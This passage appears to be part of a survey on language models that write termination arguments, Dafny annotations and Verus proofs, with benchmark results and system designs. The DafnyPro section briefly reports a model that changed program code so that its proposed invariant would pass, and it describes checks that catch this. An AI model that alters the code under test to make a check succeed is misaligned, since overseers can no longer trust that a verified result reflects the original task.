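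The four slots also seem to matter less than the overall method. In another version, the model names a class of ranking function and gives its formulas, and RAINFALL writes the code and assertions. This version solved 326 of the 358 programs, seven fewer than the full system. Counting only first answers, it solved more than the full system, 312 to 302, perhaps because filling the slots gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the model's training data may have included the benchmarks.

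Across the 170 programs, the check for changed code found 3 errors, the completeness check found 16 and UAutomizer found 5. The detected mistakes were therefore more often incomplete or badly formed termination arguments than wrong formulas.

Medley and Manolios built a process in which a language model proposes measures for ACL2s, a theorem prover that accepts a recursive function only after proving that it terminates. If a measure fails, ACL2s returns an error, a counterexample or details of the failed proof. Both models they tested did best with feedback on the latest failure and no history of earlier ones. Li and colleagues later built a similar system, RAINFALL, though they describe it as the first, to the best of their knowledge, to generate, check and refine ranking functions with a language model. RAINFALL's results also suggest that the diagnosis of a failure matters more than the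 failed attempt itself.

Medley and Manolios found that models often failed on trivial combinations of functions whose termination they could prove individually, a weakness that RAINFALL's benchmark can't reveal. In their best system, ACL2s therefore splits the function into simple loops and uses the model only for those it can't handle. This system solved 39% more problems than the best model alone, and more than three times as many as ACL2s's built-in analysis. Some of the test problems were newly generated variants, which makes memorised answers less of a concern. The result suggests that a conventional tool should do the splitting when a system like RAINFALL is extended to programs with several loops.

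### Models, costs and failures

Li and colleagues also ran RAINFALL with five models on FreqTerm's set. The costs are averages per program.

| Model | Programs proved (170) | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 163 | 2,668 | $0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 161 | 13,277 | $0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 160 | 10,741 | $0.287 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 156 | 32,004 | $0.039 |
| Qwen-Plus 3.6 | 138 | 38,132 | $0.077 |

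The top three are too close to rank with confidence, but their prices differ by a factor of 19. The DeepSeek calls for all 170 programs would cost about $2.55. Qwen-Plus used the most tokens and solved the fewest programs, fewer than Loopy or PROTON.

DeepSeek failed on nine programs, often because UAutomizer couldn't check its answer in time. Five of the nine involved remainders or nonlinear multiplication. When UAutomizer had 600 seconds instead of 60, it verified DeepSeek's ranking functions for three of those five programs. For another three programs, DeepSeek defined its functions piece by piece over large ranges of integers. UAutomizer couldn't verify these even in 600 seconds, but GPT-5.5 found functions for the same programs that UAutomizer verified within 60. A ranking function therefore has to be easy to check as well as correct. With both models and the longer time limit, RAINFALL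 would solve at least 167 of the 170 programs, and PROTON solves the other three.

### PROTON's one-billion-parameter model

PROTON, an SV-COMP winner, also uses a language model. Version 2.1 includes a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is small enough to run locally. PROTON tries its conventional method first and calls the model only if that fails.

Li and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model separately. It solved 15 of 358 programs, 11 in FreqTerm's set and 4 in Loopy's. PROTON could already solve all 15 without it, so the model added nothing on these benchmarks. Fine-tuning had some effect, since the original Llama model failed even on trivial programs. But PROTON's score of 311 here comes from its conventional part, and its win in SV-COMP is not evidence that small models are good at termination proofs.

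### Asking for a loop bound instead

Gong, Huang and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, propose asking a model for an upper limit on the number of loop iterations, which they consider easier than asking for a ranking function. They argue that ranking functions are a fragile target because a small error can invalidate the whole proof. Their system, LIFT, prompts the model for a limit, and a formal checker tests it. If the limit is too low or too hard to check, LIFT analyses the failure and gives the model feedback.

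A bound can be easier to guess than a ranking function because it can be much too high and still prove termination, while a ranking function has to fall in every iteration. In the two-phase loop, the formula 2y² + 2x + 2, calculated from the starting values, is a valid bound on the number of iterations whenever x starts above 0. For x = 5 and y = −2 it gives 20, and the loop runs seven times. The formula is not a ranking function, because it rises from 18 to 20 when the state changes from x = 8, y = 0 to x = 8, y = 1.

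But asking for a bound can shift the hard part of the proof from the model to the verifier. To prove that an iteration counter stays below the limit, the verifier needs an invariant that relates the counter to x and y. One such invariant is that the counter plus (y − 1)² + 2x never changes. This invariant contains the quadratic ranking function from the table.

Li and colleagues reply that models can write valid ranking functions if the system checks them well and gives useful feedback. In their test, RAINFALL proved termination for 161 of FreqTerm's 170 programs and LIFT for 140, with the same model and the same limit of six calls. However, some of LIFT's failures were runtime errors, and Gong and colleagues report a higher score for LIFT in their own evaluation, 152 out of 171, which would reduce RAINFALL's lead from 21 programs to nine. The totals differ because Li and colleagues removed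 one program that doesn't terminate.

Like a loop bound, a ranking function can greatly overestimate the number of iterations. The quadratic function, for example, starts at 19 for a loop that runs seven times. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they argue that ranking functions are exact while loop bounds give only an upper limit.

### Predicting termination without a proof

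Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, asked models whether each of 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025 terminates on every input. The models didn't have to justify the answer "terminates", but for "does not terminate" they had to provide a witness, a graph that describes an infinite run, for UAutomizer to check.

GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448 under the competition's rules, behind PROTON but ahead of UAutomizer. For these scores, Sultan and colleagues took ten answers to each question and changed the verdict to "unknown" unless all ten agreed. The competition penalises wrong answers heavily, and this method raised the score of GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, from −5,145 to 546.

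These scores show that the models are good at recognising termination, but their answers can't replace proofs. A tool that always answered "terminates" would be right on all 358 programs in RAINFALL's test, whereas RAINFALL gets credit only when UAutomizer verifies its argument. The conventional tools also ran under fixed time and memory limits that did not apply to the models. Medley and Manolios warn that the models may have memorised some of the answers, because the SV-COMP programs are public.

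GPT-5 was better at recognising non-termination than at proving it. When it correctly answered that a program could run forever, UAutomizer accepted its witness only 41% of the time. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, and UAutomizer rejected the other witnesses because of the runs they described.

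## How well do language models annotate Dafny programs?

RAINFALL can rely on UAutomizer to find the supporting invariants, but Dafny requires them in the program. Language models now write them well on the standard benchmark, where the best score rose from 68% of programs in 2024 to 93% in 2026. Models have more trouble with intermediate assertions, which depend on what the solver fails to prove on its own, than with invariants.

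### Restoring deleted annotations

The usual test starts with a Dafny program that verifies. Researchers delete its annotations, keep the code and specification, and ask a model to write enough annotations for Dafny to succeed again. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, use a method much like this one, which checks whether `key` occurs exactly once in an array:

```
method OnlyOnce(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (b: bool)
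  ensures b <==> multiset(a[..])[key] == 1
{
  var i, count := 0, 0;
  b := false;
  while i < a.Length
  {
    if a[i] == key { count := count + 1; }
    b := count == 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here `a[..]` means all the elements of the array, `a[..i]` means the first i, and `multiset(s)[key]` is the number of times `key` occurs in s. With the annotations restored, the part from the loop onwards becomes:

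```
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant count == multiset(a[..i])[key]
    invariant b <==> count == 1
  {
    if a[i] == key { count := count + 1; }
    b := count == 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
  assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
```

The three invariants are sufficient in principle. When the loop ends, `i` equals `a.Length`, so `count` is the number of times `key` occurs in `a[..a.Length]`. The postcondition refers to `a[..]`, which is the same sequence, but Dafny doesn't establish that they are equal until the assertion makes it compare them. The method needs no `decreases` clause because Dafny infers `a.Length - i`.

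### DafnyBench

Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) built *DafnyBench*, the benchmark that most later systems use. They downloaded about 15,000 public Dafny files from GitHub, removed duplicates and files that didn't verify, and then removed files that had no postconditions or had neither invariants nor assertions. This left 556 programs, and they added 226 from two earlier benchmarks, for a total of 782.

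The benchmark deletes every `assert` and `invariant` line from its programs but keeps any `decreases` clauses, so it barely tests whether a model can write termination measures. The prompt doesn't show where the deleted lines were. An attempt succeeds if Dafny verifies the program, the preconditions and postconditions are still there, and the model hasn't used `assume false` or switched verification off. After a failure, the model gets Dafny's error message and can try again, up to ten attempts in all.

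| Model (2024) | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 28.0% |
| Dafny alone, no annotations restored | 26.9% |

The last row is the baseline for every score on this benchmark, since more than a quarter of the programs verify without the deleted lines. CodeLlama added almost nothing to that baseline. Claude 3 Opus solved at least 56% of the programs that needed annotations.

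The best models verified about 54% of the programs on the first attempt and improved little after the fifth. Loughridge and colleagues suggested that the models were poor at using Dafny's error messages, or that the task itself was too hard for them. The success rate also fell as programs got longer and needed more annotation text.

### Laurel: finding where an assertion belongs

*Laurel* (Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) studied code from three real projects: Dafny's standard library, the authorization library Cedar and a library of Monte Carlo algorithms. Loop invariants made up less than 0.5% of the lines, and assertions made up 4–11%. Large verification projects consist mostly of lemmas, which rarely contain loops. By contrast, 600 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench have loops.

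Laurel therefore generates assertions. In one example, a lemma states that a parser splits a string such as "123.456" into the digits before the dot and everything from the dot onwards. The proof is by induction on the digits `s1`, so the lemma calls itself on `s1` without its first digit. Dafny can't complete the proof without this assertion:

```
assert s1 + "." + s2 == [s1[0]] + (s1[1..] + "." + s2);
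```

It states that removing the first character from the whole string leaves the string that the recursive call covers. As in the array example, the solver needs a hint to prove that two sequences are equal.

When Mugnier and colleagues gave a model only the lemma and the error message, it proposed three assertions. None of them helped, one was false, and all three were in the wrong place. Laurel adds two things to the prompt:

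- **A location.** Dafny's error message identifies the failed postcondition and the `else` branch that leads to it. Laurel inserts a placeholder at the end of that branch, just before Dafny checks the postcondition. Outside the branch, `s1` could be empty and `s1[0]` might not exist.
- **Similar assertions.** Laurel compares the structure of the lemma with others in the same project and takes six assertions from those that are most alike. In this case, one of them also split a sequence into its first element and the rest.

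The model then gets up to ten tries at filling the placeholder, and Dafny checks each one. Laurel produced 82 of 145 missing assertions, or 57%. Success was at least six times as likely with the placeholder as with a basic prompt, and the examples increased it by up to another 30%. This is good evidence from realistic code, but each test lemma lacked exactly one assertion, and someone writing a new proof doesn't know how many are missing. *Inferring multiple helper Dafny assertions with LLMs* (Silva, Mendes and Martins, 2025) later addresses the case where several are missing.

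### dafny-annotator: keeping whatever Dafny accepts

*dafny-annotator* (Poesia, Loughridge and Amin, 2024) uses a language model to propose annotations and a search to place them. The model proposes several at a time, each an invariant, assertion or `decreases` clause. The tool tries each one everywhere the syntax allows, keeps the first that Dafny accepts and prompts the model for more. It stops when the method verifies or after five rounds.

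This search can add at most five annotations, and a true but useless one can use up a round. It also has to find them in a workable order, because it rejects a fact that is inductive only relative to another until the other is in place.

To get training examples, Poesia and colleagues removed the last annotation from a verified program, trained the model to predict it, and repeated this until no annotations were left. They had only 1,000 training programs from the DafnyBench collection, so they also spent $10 on having GPT-4o write more. GPT-4o proposed program ideas, implemented them, added annotations and made small changes, and Dafny checked the results. The resulting dataset, DafnySynth, had 699 programs and 1,107 annotations that Dafny had accepted, although only 46 of the programs verified completely.

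| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 DafnyBench programs | 15.7% | 39.8% |
| DafnySynth | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| Both | 50.6% | 39.8% |

Llama gained nothing from the human-written programs alone but did best when DafnySynth was added to them, while CodeLlama gained nothing from that addition. Each of the 83 test programs is worth 1.2 percentage points, so some of the difference between the models could be chance.

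Poesia and colleagues tested dafny-annotator only on programs that Dafny could not verify without annotations. Its 50.6% success rate therefore comes from a harder set of programs than the usual DafnyBench scores, and later papers that list it beside those scores make dafny-annotator look worse than it was.

### DafnyPro: checking, pruning and hints

DafnyPro, which Banerjee and colleagues released in January 2026, has the model return a complete annotated program and adds three components.

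The first is a check for changed code. DafnyBench's rules protect the specification but not the program. In one example, the original code sets `b` to `a+1` before a loop, and the model proposes the invariant `a <= b <= n`. If `a` equals `n`, the invariant fails on entry to the loop because `b` is `n+1`. The model avoids this by changing the code to `b := a`. Like RAINFALL, DafnyPro removes the model's additions and rejects the answer unless the result matches the original program.

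DafnyPro's second component is a pruner, which filters the model's invariants much as Houdini does. In one program, a variable p stays at 0 throughout the loop and gets its final value afterwards. The model wrote the correct invariants but added one that gave p its final value too early, and deleting that invariant completed the proof. If pruning doesn't lead to a proof, DafnyPro restores the deleted invariants so that the model can still repair them.

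The third is a list of eight proof hints that an expert wrote. One is to assert `a[..] == a[..a.Length]`, as in the first example, and another is to assert `a[..i+1] == a[..i] + [a[i]]` for recursive functions on a growing part of an array. After a failed attempt, the model picks the hints that seem relevant.

Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to ten attempts per program, DafnyPro verified 86% of the programs in DafnyBench, about 16 percentage points more than the same model verified with only Dafny's feedback. The table breaks down the gains in percentage points.

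| Change | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing broken benchmark files | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Pruner | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Proof hints | +10.0 | +10.9 |
| **Final score** | **86.2%** | **85.7%** |

The first row reflects a correction to the benchmark, not better annotation. The script that removed DafnyBench's annotations deleted only the first line of some long invariants, and the leftover text kept 70 of the 782 programs from compiling. Excluding this correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains about 13 points, mostly from the hints.

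That fits Laurel's results, since many of the hints supply assertions the solver needs. But the score also depends on how well the eight fixed hints suit the benchmark. Banerjee and colleagues show that a model can write such hints itself by comparing a failed attempt with the reference solution. Those hints would need to be tested on different programs.

The system also verified 94% to 100% of the programs in each of three easier benchmarks. For one of them, HumanEval-Dafny, the breakdown of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gains is unreliable, because the separate gains add up to about 46 points while the overall gain reported in the text is 14 to 16 points.

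Banerjee and colleagues also used DafnyPro to train two smaller models. They collected 31,000 examples from larger models' attempts, including failures paired with correct annotations and plain-language explanations of Dafny's errors. On 197 held-out programs, with five attempts each, the 7B model verified 68% and the 14B model 70%. The 14B result combines two versions of the model. The first three attempts use a version trained on correct annotations, and the last two use a version also trained on error explanations.

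The DafnyPro paper compares its 7B model's 68% success rate with dafny-annotator's 50%, but the 7B model's test set includes programs that need no annotations. If those programs make up the same share of the test set as of the full benchmark, the model solved about 56% of the rest, which would cut its lead from 18 points to about 6. The model also had DafnyPro's pruner and hints.

### Scores with newer models

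AxDafny, from Breen and colleagues, replaces the fixed hints with a memory of earlier attempts. For each new attempt, it gives the model its last program, Dafny's errors and a running summary of lessons from earlier failures. It allows up to 20 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | With AxDafny |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 54.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning | 54.1% | 85.3% |

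GPT-5.5's first attempts were no more successful than those of the best models in 2024, but it gained more from feedback, about 34 points compared with roughly 14 for Claude 3 Opus. The larger number of attempts explains little of this difference, because most of AxDafny's gains came in the first five attempts.

Most of the progress in annotating Dafny programs since 2024 could come from better models, so a new framework may not be necessary. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a rerun of DafnyBench with the original prompts and rules. The best model verified about 89% of the programs, more than DafnyPro did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 96% of the programs were verified by at least one model.

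Small differences between these scores mean little because the systems enforce different rules. AxDafny automatically checks that the specification is unchanged but relies on a language model to catch other changes. DafnyPro compares all the code. AxDafny also verified 725 programs when only 712 originally compiled, so it must have used corrected files or removed the stray text itself.

DafnyBench's programs were also on GitHub, with their annotations, before the end of 2023. Current models may have seen many of the answers in training, and scores are now too high to distinguish the best systems. AxDafny did much worse on 250 competition problems that Breen and colleagues had newly translated into Dafny, verifying 56% overall and 28% of the hardest group. For these problems, it also had to write the code.

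### The missing conventional baseline

Researchers working on C programs can compare models with UAutomizer, a strong tool, but none of the Dafny studies here has an equivalent. The only baseline without a language model is Dafny itself, which scores 26.9% and isn't designed to invent the missing annotations. The scores show that models save people work, but they don't measure how much of that work a conventional search could do.

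Some of this annotation work looks easy to automate without a language model. A simple program could insert `a[..] == a[..a.Length]` after every loop over an array, and Houdini could filter a list of candidate invariants made of standard bounds and comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues tested their hints only with a language model, so some of the ten-point gain might be achievable without one.

### Writing the specification as well

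Faria and colleagues removed the preconditions and postconditions too. The model got ordinary code, a comment describing its purpose and a few tests, and had to write every annotation.

The tests guard against a specification that is too weak. Dafny checks a test without running the method, using only the method's specification. For example, one search method returns the position of a value, or −1 if the value is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote postconditions that covered −1 and the non-negative results but did not rule out −2. Dafny verified the code but couldn't prove the test's assertion that the result for a particular array is 1.

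Ordinary tests can miss a specification that is too strong. In another attempt, the specification required the *first* position of the value, although the comment allowed any. Faria and colleagues catch this error with tests that should fail. For example, if the value occurs at positions 0 and 3, Dafny shouldn't be able to prove that the result is 0, because 3 is also allowed.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 108 of the 110 programs within eight attempts. The human solutions to the other two used 4 and 10 lemmas. The researchers found 106 of the 110 generated specifications logically equivalent to their own.

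This study also compares repair with fresh answers for the same number of attempts, which few of the C studies did.

| Model | Five fresh answers | Five attempts with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 43.6% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4 | 29.1% | 30.9% |

Repair helped the newer models a lot and GPT-4 hardly at all, which fits the pattern on DafnyBench. However, the repair prompt also contained a list of common proof hints, so the improvement can't be attributed to the error messages alone.

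Hints are the hardest part for the models to write. In a statistical model of the results, each hint in the human solution lowered the odds of success by about 44%, compared with 7% for each line of code and 5% for each line of annotation. Repair also left unnecessary lines in the programs, making them 63% longer than the human versions. A procedure that deletes lines piece by piece, as long as the proof still works, reduced the excess length to 11%.

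### Coding agents that test invariants before proving them

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (November 2026), Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering start from a published description of an algorithm. The coding agent Claude Code, using Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, writes the specification, program and proof. A person reviews the specification, and a tool then locks it and every definition it uses, because weakening the definition of "sorted", for example, would weaken a requirement to sort without changing its wording.

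Before attempting a proof, the agent runs a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs and tests its proposed invariants in three ways:

- **Truth test:** does the invariant hold in the states that the program reaches?
- **Induction test:** if the tool alters one of those states so that the invariant still holds, does it also hold after the next step?
- **Drop test:** does the induction test fail when the tool removes one clause?

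In the ACSL loop from the first section, where x rises as y falls, the invariant 0 ≤ x < 11 passes the truth test. It can fail the induction test, because the tool could change the real state x = 3, y = 7 to x = 10, y = 5. If the invariant also includes x + y = 10, the drop test would show that this clause is needed.

These tests can distinguish a false claim from a slow proof, which a solver timeout does not, though they can't prove an invariant. In seven cases, verification still failed after the agent had tried every way of speeding it up, and the tests showed that the claim was false.

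Wesselink and colleagues verified 37 algorithms this way, with more than 74,000 lines of Dafny and 2,300 lemmas. The largest, at 9,731 lines, decides whether a graph stays connected after any two vertices are removed. To their knowledge, nobody had produced a machine-checked proof of this algorithm. These programs are far larger than DafnyBench's, which average about 53 lines.

The main difficulty was often limiting how many facts the solver had to process at once. The proof for an algorithm that analyses which points in a graph every path must pass through had 36 timeouts, even though the necessary facts were available. The agent hid most definitions from the main method and supplied their consequences through separate lemmas. This removed all timeouts and cut the solver's workload by 93%.

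Nineteen of the proofs took a day or less from the first pseudocode to successful verification, while eight took more than 50 days, partly because work had stalled. The amount of human help also varied. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up vertices in a graph, the person only chose the problem and monitored progress, but the agent could draw on a detailed earlier proof in another system. All 37 algorithms are well known and probably appear in the models' training data. Wesselink and colleagues didn't compare the workflow with human-led verification or test it with individual parts removed, so the contribution of the invariant tests is unknown.

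## How well do language models write proofs for Rust code in Verus?

Verus lets Rust programmers write specifications and proofs beside their code in almost ordinary Rust. Its proofs use the same kinds of annotation as Dafny's but often need more of them, because Verus gives its solver fewer facts by default to keep verification fast. The best models now prove 94% of the tasks in a benchmark drawn from operating systems, storage systems and other real Rust projects. However, those tasks include human-written statements of many helper lemmas, and models do worse when they have to invent the lemmas themselves.

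### What a binary search needs

Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, use a function that returns the position of `target` in a sorted array, or the position at which to insert it. This is a simplified version:

```
fn insert_position(a: Vec<i32>, target: i32) -> (pos: i32)
    requires
        1 <= a@.len() <= 10000,
        forall|i: int, j: int| 0 <= i < j < a@.len() ==> a@[i] < a@[j],
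    ensures
        0 <= pos <= a@.len(),
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < pos ==> a@[i] < target,
        forall|i: int| pos <= i < a@.len() ==> a@[i] >= target,
{
    let mut low: i32 = 0;
    let mut high: i32 = a.len() as i32 - 1;
    while low <= high
        invariant
            1 <= a@.len() <= 10000,                            // size
            0 <= low <= a@.len(),                              // low
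            -1 <= high < a@.len(),                             // high
            forall|i: int, j: int|
                0 <= i < j < a@.len() ==> a@[i] < a@[j],       // sorted
            forall|i: int| 0 <= i < low ==> a@[i] < target,    // left
            forall|i: int| high < i < a@.len() ==> a@[i] > target, // right
        decreases high + 1 - low,
    {
        let mid = (low + high) as usize / 2;
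        if a[mid] < target {
            low = mid as i32 + 1;
        } else if a[mid] > target {
            high = mid as i32 - 1;
        } else {
            return mid as i32;
        }
    }
    low
}
```

Here `a@` is the mathematical sequence that corresponds to the Rust vector `a`, and `int` is the type of unbounded integers.

| Invariant | What it is for |
|---|---|
| size | Keeps `low + high` below 20,000, so it can't overflow a 32-bit integer |
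| low, high | Keep `mid` inside the array and the result in the required range |
| sorted | Lets one comparison with the middle element rule out everything on one side of it |
| left | Proves that every element before the result is smaller than `target` |
| right | Proves that no element from the result onwards is smaller than `target` |

When the loop ends, `low` is greater than `high`, so the "left" and "right" invariants together cover the whole array. A textbook proof might mention only those two. The "size" and "sorted" invariants repeat the preconditions, because Verus requires a loop's invariants to restate any precondition the loop relies on. The printed example omits "sorted", which the proof would need under Verus's default settings.

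The invariants also depend on each other. Sun and colleagues found that the bounds on `low` and `high` depend on "size", and that "left" and "right" depend on the bounds. An annotator who writes the invariant "right" correctly but omits a bound will still see errors.

Facts that begin with `forall` cause another difficulty because the solver can't try every value of the variable. It applies such a fact only when an expression that matches a pattern, called a trigger, appears in the proof. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, warn that if the trigger is badly chosen, the solver may never use an invariant that is true and present.

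### AutoVerus: a procedure copied from experts

When Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) were working on *AutoVerus*, GitHub had fewer than ten projects written in Verus. With so few examples to learn from, they interviewed several of Verus's developers and turned the advice into instructions for GPT-4o.

AutoVerus works in three phases:

1. **Draft.** GPT-4o writes five versions of the loop invariants. AutoVerus ranks them by how many functions and loops Verus verifies, and then by how few errors remain.
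2. **Refine.** Four prompts look for common omissions, such as preconditions that the loop needs, array lengths, wrong ranges in `forall` and facts that hold only in some iterations.
3. **Debug.** AutoVerus picks one of Verus's error messages and uses a prompt written for that type of error. It fixes type errors first, then possible overflows and array accesses, because Verus won't check an invariant properly until these are gone.

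AutoVerus also merges drafts and prunes them with Houdini. In one program with four loops, the best draft lacked the precondition N < 1000 in its last loop, so Verus reported a possible overflow. Another draft had that precondition but lacked the length of an array. The merged version had both, and Verus accepted it.

AutoVerus used its debugging phase to verify a function that lists the first n Fibonacci numbers. Each new number is the sum of the previous two, and the precondition guarantees only that the nth number fits in 32 bits. To prove that the earlier sums also fit, GPT-4o wrote a lemma stating that the sequence never decreases. Verus couldn't prove the lemma at first, and AutoVerus needed three more rounds of debugging to complete the proof.

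Yang and colleagues tested AutoVerus on VerusBench, a set of 150 small programs that they built mostly by translating older benchmarks. They left out programs that Verus can verify without annotations. The baseline called GPT-4o repeatedly for up to ten minutes per program. Its prompt summarised AutoVerus's instructions and included the answers to four of the test programs.

| Source | Programs | Solved by drafting | Added by refining | Added by debugging | AutoVerus total | Baseline |
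|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffy (arrays and loops) | 38 | 26 | 12 | 0 | 38 | 5 |
| MBPP (short coding tasks) | 78 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 68 | 43 |
| CloverBench (textbook programs) | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| Verus tutorials and libraries | 23 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 20 | 11 |
| **Total** | **150** | **78** | **22** | **37** | **137** | **67** |

AutoVerus had up to three tries per program, but the extra tries don't explain its lead. Even with a limit of 30 seconds per program, it solved 81 programs, while the baseline solved fewer than 40. Merging completed 14 proofs and Houdini completed 16.

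The Diffy programs need little more than loop invariants, and AutoVerus solved all of them without debugging. The MBPP programs often need assertions and lemmas too, and AutoVerus failed to solve ten of them. The debugging prompts' success rates show a similar difference.

| Verus's error | Repair attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant not preserved | 85 | 92% |
| Postcondition fails | 26 | 69% |
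| Invariant fails on entry | 131 | 64% |
| Assertion fails | 310 | 47% |
| Possible overflow | 73 | 42% |

These rates are only a rough guide, because a repair counts as successful if it reduces the number of errors of that type, and the model can sometimes do that by deleting the failed annotation.

AutoVerus solved 91% of programs in its original test, but 39% of nearly the same programs when other researchers ran it with GPT-4o on a newer version of Verus. They attribute the decline to changes in Verus. Instructions written by hand for each type of error evidently need updating when Verus changes. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 84% when it simply received Verus's error messages and 75% when it ran inside AutoVerus.

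### Turning an error message into concrete values

Those tests come from Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, who built a system that repairs proofs with counterexamples. Suppose the binary search lacks its "sorted" invariant. Verus reports that "left" is not preserved, but not why. A counterexample makes the reason clear:

- **Before the iteration:** a = [9, 1, 7], target = 5, low = 0, high = 2.
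- **After the iteration:** low = 2, because the middle element is 1. The "left" invariant now claims that 9 is less than 5.

The precondition rules out this unsorted array, so no run can reach the state. The "left" invariant is correct, and the loop just needs another invariant stating that the array is sorted.

Suppose we restore "sorted" but start "right" at `high` instead of just after it. With a = [1, 3, 5] and target = 5, the program reaches low = 2 and high = 2 after one iteration, where "right" would require 5 > 5. A real run reaches this state, so "right" is wrong, and strengthening the other invariants won't help.

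Verus's solver rarely produces a readable counterexample. For one short function that finds a maximum, Verus generated a query of 7,083 lines, and the solver returned "unknown". In the solver's log, the array had 1,681 elements, most of them without values. ExVerus instead prompts the model to write a much smaller query about only the failed invariant, with the program's variable names and perhaps an array of two elements. The solver then fills in the values.

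The model can translate the invariant incorrectly, so ExVerus tests the result. It copies the loop body into a separate function, inserts the counterexample's values and turns the invariants into assertions before and after the body. Verus must then report the expected failure. This test works only for invariants, and it doesn't show whether a run can reach the state. ExVerus uses the model to assess reachability, then prompts it for either a replacement or a stronger set of invariants. ExVerus generates five repairs and keeps the one that excludes the most counterexamples.

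In one VerusBench program, the invariant `sum[0] <= i` fails on entry to the loop because the program doesn't set `sum[0]` until the first iteration. AutoVerus tried 16 times to fix this error and failed. ExVerus found the counterexample i = 0, `sum[0]` = 1, and the model changed the invariant to `i > 0 ==> sum[0] <= i`.

The next table gives success rates in percent for three ways of repairing a proof. With "Messages", the model receives Verus's error messages. "Values" adds counterexamples and general repair advice, but not the test or the specialised repair prompts.

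| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.1: messages | Values | Full ExVerus | Sonnet 4.5: messages | Values | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench (146) | 60.3 | 64.4 | 71.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
| Translated DafnyBench (67) | 73.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HumanEval (68) | 11.8 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 41.2 |
| LeetCode (28) | 10.7 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| Rewritten VerusBench (266) | 61.3 | 65.4 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 85.7 | 90.6 |

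Counterexamples alone helped DeepSeek on four of the five benchmarks but made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.5. The full system helped both, most clearly on the HumanEval problems, where Sonnet 4.5 solved 28 instead of 20. Some of that gain could come from generating five repairs at each step rather than from better diagnosis. Yang and colleagues don't report a version that generates and ranks five repairs without counterexamples.

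The number of counterexamples mattered less. Of 187 proofs that each contained one bad invariant, ExVerus repaired 106 using ten counterexamples and 100 using one.

### Data structures and whole systems

To verify a data structure, someone must first define the abstract value it represents and the facts that must hold between operations. VeriStruct prompts a model to write these definitions, the functions' specifications and the proofs. Antoneac and colleagues report that it succeeded on ten of eleven Rust modules and verified 128 of 129 functions. These figures don't measure the same ability as AutoVerus's results, because VeriStruct writes its own specifications and code is easier to prove against a weak specification.

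Antoneac and colleagues had less success with a doubly linked list, in which every node must agree with its neighbours on both sides. Claude wrote a specification and proof for all eight operations, but assumed eleven facts without proving them. After a call that can modify the list, Verus keeps only the facts about the list that the called function's specification guarantees, so the proof must often save a copy of the earlier state and specify which fields haven't changed.

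*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) covers larger systems. Its 849 proof tasks come from eight open-source Rust projects, including an operating system, a memory allocator, a key-value store and a controller for the cluster manager Kubernetes. Each task is one function or lemma in a file with all the definitions it needs. The model gets the statements of any helper lemmas that the human proof used and can use them without proving them.

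| Average per task | VerusBench | HumanEval-Verus | VeruSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 8 | 25 | 498 |
| Lines of proof | 11 | 29 | 54 |
| Lines of loop invariants | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 0.96 | 2.6 |

Loop invariants make up less than 2% of the proofs in VeruSAGE, compared with 64% in VerusBench. The Laurel paper reports a similar difference between Dafny benchmarks and real Dafny projects. A tool that excels at writing loop invariants may therefore help little with systems verification, which relies more on lemmas, proofs by induction and hints about `forall`.

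Yang and colleagues ran the models in a general coding agent and in an agent they had designed for Verus, which has more than 16 specialised components.

| Model | General coding agent | Verus agent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | – |

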